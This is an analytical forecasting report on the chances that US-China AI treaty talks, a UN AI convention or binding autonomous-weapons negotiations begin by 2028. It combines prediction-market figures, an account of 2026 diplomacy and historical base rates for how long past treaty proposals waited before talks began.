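Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, unlike at the workshop, where only a small invited group answered the questions. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened in March 2024 and concerns treaties that control or monitor AI development. The 2025 part of the question resolved as no on 1 January 2025, so "2030" evidently means the start of 2030. In October 2024, the Metaculus crowd gave a 20% chance for 2030, 30% for 2035 and 37% for 2040. In 2025, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, a collection of related questions, showed 16% for 2030 and 25% for 2035.

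On the companion question about signing such a treaty, 19 Metaculus forecasters in January 2025 gave a 35% chance by 2030 and 59% by 2035. After seven more people joined, the figures were 26% and 40%. A few newcomers can shift the result of such a small group considerably, so the drop may reflect a change in who answered as much as any change in the world.

The answers to the two questions also fit together oddly. Together they imply that if both countries sign by 2030, there is about a 62% chance (16% divided by 26%) that both will also be bound by then. Being bound that soon would be very fast for a treaty that needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The forecasters may have expected an executive agreement, or the answers may fit poorly because they came from two small, partly different groups that didn't compare them.

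Larger groups of forecasters have since given lower probabilities for narrower events. In a list that accompanied Metaculus' *US restricts compute before 2026?* in June 2026, 144 forecasters gave a 9% chance that the two countries will agree before 2029 to limit frontier AI development. In a similar list beside Metaculus' *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026?*, 110 forecasters gave a 5% chance that a treaty limiting artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be signed before 2030. AGI is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

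The 5% is lower than the 9%, despite the later deadline, because the US-China question requires a treaty, which is harder to get than an "agreement". An agreement could be a political commitment, so the 9% includes outcomes that would not count for the US-China question. The 5% is also far below the 26% for signing any treaty that controls or monitors AI. This is partly because two governments could agree to monitor AI without limiting it, and may also be partly because the 26% comes from a small group.

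Fewer forecasts bear on the UN question. The closest is Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety*, which requires participation by at least three members of the G7 group of rich democracies. In July 2026, 86 forecasters gave it a 35% chance. Governments can set up an organisation through a political declaration, without a treaty or China's participation, so this figure reflects confidence in cooperation more than in binding negotiations. The main reasons listed against it included American opposition to international oversight, and those in favour included the possibility that a disaster would force governments to cooperate.

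In an older Metaculus question, *US TikTok ban or forced sale?*, 11 people gave a US-China AI treaty a 1% chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5% if it did not. The condition was met, and no treaty followed. That outcome is consistent with the low forecast, but one case cannot show whether 1% was more accurate than 5%.

### Prediction markets with few traders

Manifold is a prediction market where people bet play money, and the current price serves as the forecast. Prices are most informative when many traders compete to correct them, but Manifold's markets on AI treaties have often had ten traders or fewer.

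In May 2026, Manifold displayed a 25% chance of a shared US-China safety benchmark by the end of 2027, but nobody had traded, so this was only the market's opening price. The automated system that wrote the question estimated 7%. A reader who saw only the headline figure would mistake it for a crowd's forecast.

Manifold's *Which AI Hardware Governance Scenarios Will Come True?* had the highest estimate, a 34% chance in May 2026 that both countries would sign an AI development treaty by 2030 that uses verification mechanisms built into chips. Only three people had traded. A non-binding document would also count, so the market could resolve yes without any treaty negotiations.

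In March 2026, Manifold's *AI Singularity (props)* gave a 6% chance that the United States and China would sign an agreement before 2027 restricting frontier AI research to reduce extinction risks. That estimate covered about nine months. At the same rate, the chance by the end of 2028 would be about 20%, roughly double what the much larger Metaculus crowd gave for a similar event. Manifold's estimate may be higher because traders gain little by tying up their play money for months to push a price from 6% down to 1%, so unlikely events can stay overpriced.

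Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which has a deadline at the end of 2033, stood at 23% in March 2026. Its rules are unusually careful, but they don't fit the US-China question either. The halt must be binding or enforced, with real means of catching and punishing violations, but it need not include China. An American-led coalition would qualify if it stopped its own development and committed to coercing others with sanctions and credible threats of something stronger. The most severe limits on AI could then arrive without any negotiation between Washington and Beijing.

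### What each forecast measures

The forecasts with direct relevance to an international agreement differ in what they count and how many people stand behind them.

| Forecast | Event | Chance | People | What a yes would imply about talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus workshop, 2023 | Both countries sign a treaty on transparency over large training runs by 2030 | 16% | 5 or 6 on average | Binding talks almost certainly came first |
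| Metaculus, 2025 | Both are party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development by 2030 | 16% | 22 | Talks began and finished early enough for both to accept the result, unless they joined an existing treaty |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Both sign such a treaty before 2030 | 26% | 26 | Talks began, unless they signed an existing treaty |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | Both reach an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 | 9% | 144 | Perhaps only talks on a political commitment |
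| Metaculus, June 2026 | Both sign an AGI-limiting treaty before 2030 | 5% | 110 | Binding talks began, possibly as late as 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | At least three G7 countries join a new AI safety organisation before 2029 | 35% | 86 | Little, since the organisation might not need a treaty |
| Manifold, March 2026 | Both sign an agreement restricting frontier research before 2027 | 6% | About 10 | Some negotiation, perhaps without a binding aim |
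| Manifold, March 2026 | An enforced moratorium by the end of 2033 | 23% | 9 | Perhaps none with China |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Both sign a treaty with chip-based verification by 2030 | 34% | 3 | Perhaps only talks on a non-binding text |
| Manifold, May 2026 | Both commit to a shared safety benchmark by the end of 2027 | 25% | 0 | A first step only |

### Expert forecasts of related events

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a more systematic source of opinion, a project that regularly surveys 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good prediction records). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the project's survey of May and June 2026. The report's highlights do not include a treaty forecast, but they cover two events that could affect the chance of a treaty.

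The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. Any one of those governments could act alone, whereas a US-China treaty needs two rivals to agree, so the 25% figure should be well above the chance of treaty talks. A restriction might also come from rivalry. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. That order did not count for the forecast because the models were already public, and it did not seem to be a move towards cooperation with China.

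The other event is a serious accident or attack. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it would come by 2031 at 25%. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 16% by 2031.

Participants in the 2023 workshop gave an 80% chance of a "moderate AI catastrophe" by 2030. They counted any disaster that led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. Such statements are much more common than events that kill 50 people, so the higher estimate does not show that the participants were far more pessimistic. They also estimated that a moderate catastrophe would raise the chance of American limits on computing power by 2025 from 10% to 30%. A forecaster who uses that threefold increase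 has to use the same definition of catastrophe, and the increase applies only to one country's domestic policy.

### From a signed treaty back to the start of talks

A forecast that two countries will sign a treaty can be turned into a rough forecast that they will negotiate. If a treaty can only come out of negotiations, then

chance of negotiations = chance of a treaty ÷ chance of a treaty if negotiations begin.

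The most useful starting point is the Metaculus crowd's 5% estimate for an AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030, because 110 people contributed and the event clearly involves a treaty. The implied chance that negotiations open is 10% if half of them would produce a signature in time, and 20% if only a quarter would. Guest's historical averages of 3.3 to 4.5 years make the lower success rate more likely, since at that pace most talks that open in 2027 or 2028 would miss the deadline. But forecasters may have pictured a hurried deal after a shock, in which case more talks would finish in time.

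The implied range is sensitive to small errors, and would fall to between 6% and 12% if the crowd's true belief were 3%. The US-China question counts talks on oversight as well as on limits, which makes a yes more likely, but the talks must open by the end of 2028, a year before the deadline for the treaty, which makes a yes less likely. A range of 10% to 20% is therefore a reasonable estimate of what the crowd believed in June 2026, though it is much less certain than a direct forecast from the same people would be.

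All of these forecasts also predate the dialogue and incident channel that the US and China agreed on in September 2026. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next exchange was due by November. Forecasters who already expected a dialogue like this have little reason to raise their estimates, while those who thought even a first step unlikely should raise theirs more. Either way, less time remains before the end of 2028 than in June.

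## Where the first steps stand in December 2026

By 5 December 2026, governments had taken first steps on all three subjects but had not adopted a negotiating mandate on any. Work on autonomous weapons had gone furthest, because states had agreed to write a text. The United States and China had a dialogue and a planned incident channel. The UN had a scientific panel, a discussion forum and an idea that a foreign minister had raised in a speech.

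### The United States and China

The American and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and each side published its own account of the meeting. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political commitment, and no talks on a binding version followed. The governments held no second round of the Geneva talks before Biden left office in January 2025.

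The next official dialogue came in New York in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI. That description leaves out the 2024 talks, which a forecaster should count because they are the only earlier US-China AI dialogue, and it lapsed after a single meeting.

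Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks in New York, whereas the White House, the State Department and China's foreign ministry had run the 2024 talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security.

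Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published statements on 26 September. They agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. They announced no document to sign on AI.

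The incident channel is still mostly a plan. Bessent wants each government to be able to alert the other quickly when one of its own models is involved in a serious incident, which is weaker than requiring it to do so. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

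#### Comparing the two accounts

The American and Chinese statements agree on the main points, which are the channel, the dialogue and its purpose of exchanging views. They differ slightly on timing. Stan reported that the next exchange was due "by November", while Xinhua said it was due in November.

They also use different names for the technology. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Xinhua's English report of the agreement uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, so a headline about a "super intelligence dialogue" does not mean the two countries are discussing limits on machines that surpass humans.

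The leaders' own remarks were further apart. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi said that the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI for good and to keep it under human control. Unlike Trump's remark, Xi's leaves room for new rules. But it is weak evidence that China wants a treaty, because almost any government can endorse keeping AI "under human control", and speakers at the UN Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before.

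#### The November round

It is unclear whether the AI dialogue planned for November took place. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent announcing the launch of a new dialogue. Six days later EconoTimes still described the talks as due, so Bessent probably meant that the two sides had set up the dialogue, not that they had met. Brookings' notice for an online event on 23 November, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), describes both countries as moving forward with the dialogue and the channel, which could be true whether or not they had met.

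The round is unconfirmed for now. If it took place, it was another exchange of views, which most forecasters would have expected after September. Proof that it did not take place would be somewhat more informative, because the 2024 dialogue failed at the same point.

#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If his account is correct, this was the most specific AI commitment of the autumn. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which reprints a Reuters report, also mentions "other safeguards" but does not list them.

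In the interview, Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major military actions" and a "major military operation". A rule about any military decision would cover a drone choosing its own target, while a rule about major operations might let machines carry out an attack once a general had ordered it.

The Reuters report quotes no Chinese official confirming the Shenzhen agreement. The 2024 Lima commitment on nuclear weapons covers less but is better supported, because both governments published it after the meeting.

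Even if the Shenzhen agreement were binding, it would not resolve the US-China question as yes, because it would restrict how armed forces use AI, not how anyone develops or releases advanced models. It would not resolve the weapons question as yes either, because that question requires more than two states.

While Bessent was praising the agreement on television, American diplomats in Geneva were resisting a binding text on autonomous weapons. The administration seems comfortable with two presidents stating a principle of human involvement, but unwilling to accept it as law.

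#### What neither side promised

Neither government has promised to negotiate a binding text on AI or named negotiators for such talks. Neither has offered to limit the training or release of advanced models, or to let the other monitor its laboratories.

The United States and China kept competing on AI despite their contacts, and the intention to keep competing can itself be a reason to want a hotline. In the same CNBC interview, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres.

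The autumn's diplomacy is modest evidence for a yes on the US-China question. Trump and Xi are meeting unusually often, with a fourth meeting due in Miami in December, so they could agree to open negotiations quickly if they wanted to. But everything they have agreed on so far concerns accidents and military use, and a yes requires talks on something they have not publicly discussed.

### The United Nations

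The General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025, both limited to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who assess research on the technology's risks and benefits. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, companies and other groups, first met in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs summarise the discussion, so participants do not have to negotiate an agreed text.

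Neither body has the power to open treaty talks. The panel could still influence whether talks open, by giving governments an agreed account of the dangers. Supporters of a convention can use the Dialogue to look for allies.

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The vote shows that the Assembly can act on AI over American objections, although appointing scientists is much easier than opening negotiations on a treaty.

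#### Singapore's proposal

"We must explore all options," Balakrishnan told the Assembly on 26 September, "including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards." His words were more tentative than the headlines, which said that Singapore had proposed a UN convention. He also suggested that AI might need an international institution to set common technical standards, and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Telecommunication Union as examples. As Garekar reports the speech, it included no draft resolution, negotiating body or timetable.

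Raising an idea in a speech is one of the least risky first steps, because a minister can drop it without embarrassment if nobody responds. A draft resolution with co-sponsors would be a much stronger signal, because its sponsors would have to agree on wording and risk losing a vote.

In the speech, Balakrishnan did call for measures that could become real obligations: rigorous testing before companies deploy AI systems, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. Talks on such a convention would also count under the US-China question if it required tests of advanced models and both countries took part.

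#### Who supports it

Few governments have publicly backed Singapore's specific idea, but more have supported binding rules in general. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a common international legal framework for AI in his speech to the Assembly. In the same week, the European Union and more than 20 countries, including Singapore, signed a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for binding international oversight of frontier AI models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies.

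Those signatories may come to support the Singapore convention, but they signed a different document, and governments can oversee AI without a framework convention. Twenty countries are also only about a tenth of the UN's 193 members, although the share is higher if the EU's signature counts for all 27 of its member states.

Company leaders have also asked for international rules, though only states can put a mandate to the vote. On 23 September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, told the Security Council that AI threatened global security. Amodei suggested that countries begin with small agreements that all could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build systems to verify one another's commitments. A mandate limited to biological weapons would be too narrow to count for the UN question.

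#### The American and Chinese responses

Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have replied to Singapore directly, but Trump's view is fairly clear. On 22 September, four days before Balakrishnan spoke, he told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He would find it hard to accept a UN convention on AI without seeming to reverse that position.

China has been more welcoming to UN work on AI while building an institution of its own. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says it appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI instead of leaving a few American companies in charge. The organisation is not a UN body, so a treaty mandate adopted there would not count for the UN question. The organisation may also reduce China's interest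 in a UN convention, since Beijing has more influence over a forum it founded.

Developing countries may be harder to win over than the vote on the scientific panel suggests. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many governments share the worry that rules on advanced AI would mostly protect the countries that already have it. Balakrishnan seemed to anticipate this when he said any lasting approach must give every state a meaningful stake. A mandate could probably pass without American support, but it would need the votes of many poorer countries, which may ask for access to the technology in return.

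### Autonomous weapons

States came much closer to a mandate on autonomous weapons. On 4 September, after three years of work, a CCW expert group adopted a report by consensus, its chair told a preparatory committee (United Nations, 2026). The report contained the "elements" required by the 2023 mandate, and the November conference endorsed them.

A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), summarises the experts' elements. Under these, states should keep autonomous weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the targets, duration and area of an attack, and be able to deactivate the weapons where feasible. Responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine. The ICRC objected that the experts had only restated general principles of humanitarian law. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot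 predict, but the experts had not agreed on either.

On 29 October, the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Some states may have supported talks in the CCW because any military power could block the result there, so the vote doesn't show that all 163 would negotiate a treaty in another forum. Stop Killer Robots counted only 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

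#### What each side wanted

Before the conference, the United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding document would be best because states could revise it as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that nobody had shown a need for new legal restrictions, and that careful use of autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year, while Schialer's draft gave negotiators two years.

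| | Text to be produced | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven-country proposal | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer's draft | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision adopted in November | An instrument of unsettled legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

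The decision combines Schialer's deadline with the American number of meeting days. The experts have only 20 meeting days to produce their text, compared with 25 under the seven-country proposal and 30 under Schialer's. The American plan would also have allowed 30 days before the first version was due. The short deadline pleased supporters of a treaty, but it leaves little time to settle disputes that have lasted through more than ten years of talks.

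#### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for binding rules, so he is not neutral, but his description of the changing drafts is specific and consistent with the wire reports.

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on Monday. Early in the week, a clear majority supported Schialer's proposal for a protocol, but by Thursday evening all its main provisions were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed on. One suggested change would have replaced "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". Delegates spent part of Friday discussing a "framework protocol", a term that few of them seemed to understand, since the CCW is itself a framework treaty.

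Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions. They accepted an instrument with both binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption that it would be a protocol, and later gave up the presumption. Under the text on the screen at about two on Saturday morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

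For a forecaster, the important loss came when the majority gave up the word "protocol", and with it the treaty mandate. News reports understandably concentrated on the later loss of the verb "negotiate", but the two o'clock text no longer required a binding result, so it would not have satisfied the weapons question even with that verb in it.

#### Who objected

The final document names no objectors, but the accounts agree that Russia and the United States were the main obstacles, and Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. Løvold blames both great powers in his headline, but most of the specific objections he describes from the last night are Russian. He also reports hallway talk that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

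The United States and Russia both object, Russia at least as firmly, so a change of policy in Washington alone would probably not be enough to open negotiations.

Instead of blocking negotiations, the United States and Russia could have let other states negotiate a CCW protocol and then stayed out, since a protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol on blinding lasers, for example, had 111 parties in May 2026, while the CCW itself had 128. Their refusal to do this suggests that they expect a treaty to put pressure on them even if they never sign it, and this reason for blocking one will not disappear by 2028.

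#### What the decision commits states to

The experts must try to produce an instrument that sets out how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law. They will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further. Their report to the 2028 meeting of CCW members must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

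The decision does not require the experts to agree. Both the expert group and the CCW members who will receive its report work by consensus, so a binding protocol would have to get past the same objectors twice, in the expert group and again at the 2028 meeting.

The outcome still goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts now have to write the instrument itself and not just list what it might contain. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see it positively or negatively. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted states to launch negotiations on a binding agreement in 2026, and they did not. A diplomat quoted by Geo News took some comfort that a protocol "remains a possibility".

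Both reactions are reasonable, but the pessimistic one is the better basis for forecasting the CCW itself. States avoided the question of legal status in the texts they drafted in 2021, 2023 and 2026. An agreed text in 2028 would make it easier to adopt a protocol, but only if the objectors changed their minds about binding law.

The other possibility is to leave the CCW. Løvold argues that governments serious about rules on AI weapons will now have to do so, and the October vote shows that a large majority in the General Assembly would support at least some kind of action. Some of those countries would not join a treaty process without the military powers. Japan, for example, told the UN in 2024 that it wanted effective rules instead of legally binding ones, and that countries with advanced technology had to take part. 日本時事新聞 defends that position, arguing that a protocol without Russia,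 China, North Korea and the United States would restrain Japan but not its neighbours.

The seven countries that proposed a one-year negotiation are the natural candidates to start a process elsewhere. They would need to recruit at least 33 more states to reach the threshold of 40, or persuade the General Assembly to adopt a mandate by majority vote. By early December they had not publicly committed to either.

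### The steps still missing

| Question | Furthest step reached by 5 December 2026 | Step still missing |
|---|---|---|
| US-China question | An AI dialogue and an agreement to set up an incident channel (September), and an American report that both presidents want humans involved in military AI decisions (November) | A shared aim of a binding text on limiting or overseeing advanced AI, followed by a first formal negotiating session |
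| UN question | Singapore's suggestion of a framework convention, and a separate declaration for binding oversight signed by more than 20 countries and the EU (September) | A decision by the General Assembly or another UN body to negotiate a binding text |
| Weapons question | A CCW decision to elaborate an instrument of unsettled legal status by 2028 (November) | A mandate for a binding text, from the CCW by consensus, from a UN body, or from at least forty states acting together |

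## How often and how fast past proposals reached the negotiating table

Many treaties began as proposals that other governments ignored for years. Formal talks on nuclear non-proliferation started almost seven years after the idea was proposed, and formal talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons still haven't started after 33 years. Forecasters can use these delays to estimate a base rate for AI treaty talks, but the estimate depends on which proposals they include and when they count each delay as starting.

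### Sixteen proposals

In the table below, a wait begins when a government or intergovernmental body first formally called for a separate treaty on the subject. It ends at the first formal session to negotiate a binding text, the same kind of event that decides the US-China question. For proposals that have not reached that session, the wait is counted to 5 December 2026. The table omits autonomous weapons because those talks are among the things the rate should help predict.

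| Subject | First formal proposal | Talks began | Years waiting | Main powers at the talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | April 1954, India | October 1958 | 4.6 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| Nuclear non-proliferation | October 1958, Ireland | July 1965 | 6.8 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, but not France or China |
| Strategic nuclear arms | January 1964, United States | November 1969 | 5.8 | United States, Soviet Union |
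| Biological weapons | August 1968, Britain | July 1969 | 0.9 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain |
| Chemical weapons | March 1972, Soviet Union and allies | February 1984 | 11.9 | All |
| Ozone layer | May 1981, UN Environment Programme's governing council | January 1982 | 0.7 | All the main producers of ozone-depleting chemicals |
| Weapons in space | August 1981, Soviet Union | Not begun | 45.3 | None |
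| Climate | December 1988, UN General Assembly | February 1991 | 2.2 | All |
| Forests | July 1990, G7 | Not begun | 36.4 | None |
| Fissile material cut-off | September 1993, United States | Not begun | 33.2 | None |
| Landmines | August 1994, Sweden | September 1997 | 3.1 | United States (did not sign), but not Russia or China |
| Nuclear weapons prohibition | December 1996, UN General Assembly | March 2017 | 20.3 | No nuclear-armed state |
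| High seas | February 2006, European Union | September 2018 | 12.6 | All |
| US-Russia-China nuclear arms control | April 2019, United States | Not begun | 7.7 | None |
| Pandemics | November 2020, European Union | February 2022 | 1.3 | All (the United States left in 2025) |
| Plastics | September 2021, Rwanda and Peru | November 2022 | 1.2 | All |

Non-proliferation is one of the easier cases to put dates on. Frank Aiken, Ireland's foreign minister, put a draft resolution on the subject to the General Assembly's political committee on 17 October 1958 (Aiken, 1958). The negotiations took place in Geneva in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the superpowers had agreed to create in 1961. *The Nonproliferation Treaty*, a history of the talks, dates the committee's main effort on the subject from the end of July 1965. According to the committee's *Draft of the Report of the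 Committee of 18 Nations* (1968), the United States submitted a draft treaty on 17 August and the Soviet Union followed on 24 September. France did not use its seat because, according to a declassified U.S. Department of State history, President de Gaulle regarded the committee as a propaganda exercise.

### From waiting years to a probability

Twelve of the sixteen proposals (75%) led to talks. That figure is little use for a forecast with a deadline, because it counts talks that began after eight months the same as talks that began after twenty years. Those twelve took about six years on average, but this average leaves out the four proposals that have not yet led to talks.

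A rate uses all sixteen cases. It is the number of starts divided by the total number of years that the proposals spent waiting, including those that never got anywhere. Suppose a list has 10 starts in 100 waiting years. The rate is 0.10 starts per year, and the chance that a waiting proposal reaches talks within *t* years is

1 − exp(−rate × *t*).

Here exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. The term exp(−rate × *t*) is the chance that talks have still not begun after *t* years, provided the chance is the same at every moment. Over two years this gives

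1 − exp(−0.10 × 2) = 0.18,

or about 18%. Simply doubling the annual rate would give 20%, which is slightly too high because a proposal that reaches talks in the first year can't do so again in the second.

In the table, the twelve successful proposals waited a combined 71.4 years and the other four have waited 122.6 years, which makes 194.0 in all. The rate is 12 ÷ 194.0 = 0.062 per year. From 5 December 2026 to the end of 2028 is 2.07 years, so the chance for a typical proposal is

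1 − exp(−0.062 × 2.07) = 0.12.

With only twelve starts, luck alone could have made the count a few higher or lower. A 90% confidence interval for the rate runs from 0.036 to 0.100 per year, which implies a 7% to 19% chance that negotiations begin by the end of 2028. The interval accounts only for luck and assumes that the list is a fair sample.

### When leading powers had to limit themselves

Most proposals that quickly reached negotiations required little of the strongest countries at first. The ozone convention, for example, began with general aims. An agreement to limit advanced AI would require the United States and China to restrain themselves in a field both consider vital, so the fairer comparison is with proposals that required leading powers to cap or give up their own capabilities.

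Seven proposals in the table clearly fit that description and would achieve little without the powers concerned. Talks began on four of them (the test ban, strategic arms, biological weapons and chemical weapons) after a combined 23.2 years. The other three, on weapons in space, fissile material and three-way nuclear arms control, have gone a combined 86.2 years without talks. The rate is therefore 4 ÷ 109.4 = 0.037 starts per year, which gives about a 7% chance of talks starting by the end of 2028. With only four starts, the 90% interval is wide, from 3% to 16%.

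The proposals to ban landmines and nuclear weapons also required sacrifices from leading powers, but those talks began without most of these powers. If a forecast requires particular countries to take part, neither proposal has yet reached negotiations. Adding the 62 years since governments first made these proposals lowers the estimate to about 5%.

Two nuclear proposals that went to the same Geneva body show how much it matters who has to give something up. The non-proliferation treaty, which reached talks in under seven years, let the five existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and asked everyone else to do without. A ban on producing fissile material, the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in warheads, has never reached talks. *Proposed Fissile Material (Cut-off) Treaty (FMCT)*, a profile by the nuclear security organisation NTI, explains that the ban would mainly bind those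 five powers and India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, since other members of the non-proliferation treaty have already accepted such limits.

The three-way arms control proposal is the closest parallel because it involves both governments in the US-China question. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for such agreements, reports that Beijing has repeatedly rejected the idea since Trump first raised it in 2019. China has suggested instead that nuclear-armed states promise one another not to use nuclear weapons first. After the September 2026 summit, the White House said that Trump had called for three-way talks, but the Chinese account did not mention them. One case can't establish a rate, but this one is a reason not to forecast much above 7%.

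The figure could also be higher, because the table counts only the first negotiation on each subject, and governments have sometimes opened later rounds quickly, such as the New START talks in 2009. Adding three such rounds, each after a two-year wait, would make the rate 7 ÷ 115.4 = 0.061 and raise the chance to 12%. But those negotiators had an earlier agreement to build on, and the United States and China have none on AI. Follow-up talks also don't always happen. New START expired in February 2026, and L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* reports that drafters at that year's review conference removed a call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor.

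These rates apply only after someone has made a formal proposal. Neither Washington nor Beijing has proposed binding limits on advanced AI to the other. A third country's proposal can count, as India's did for the test ban, and the declaration led by Finland and Norway in September 2026 arguably counts for AI. If it doesn't, someone must still make a proposal, so the chance is below 7%.

### What larger datasets can add

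Political scientists have studied many more than sixteen negotiations, but most of their data begin where a forecast of the start of talks ends.

Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, introduced a database of 170 agreements, recording how long each negotiation lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used 168 of these to study what makes negotiations long. She found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, negotiations took longer for security agreements but were shorter on other subjects. If this holds for AI, a proposal from a UN agency might speed up a convention on testing standards but slow down one that governments see as arms control.

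The average that Guest took from Simonelli's data, 2.9 years from first proposal to signature, includes at least part of the wait before talks. The twelve successful proposals in the table took about twice as long just to reach a first session. This is probably because the table lists famous treaties, many of them contested, while a broad sample also includes agreements that met little resistance. A forecaster who thinks an AI convention would be fairly uncontroversial should expect a shorter wait than the table suggests.

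Simonelli's data can't supply a base rate, however, because they cover only completed agreements.

Studies of trade and other agreements have similar limits. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, measured the time from the start of talks to their conclusion for 88 regional trade agreements. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements with no end date took twice as long to bargain over as short-term ones. That result helps in estimating when talks on a temporary AI agreement might finish, but is little help in estimating whether they would start.

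Data on failed negotiations are much rarer. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, collected some by searching for cases in which European governments tried and failed to form military alliances. His later book covers negotiations between 1815 and 1945 that involved at least one European state and no more than five participants. *Roundtable XII-7* (Fuhrmann, Kim and colleagues, 2021), a collection of reviews of the book, reports that half of the negotiations he analysed failed. Counting only signed treaties may therefore miss about half of past negotiations.

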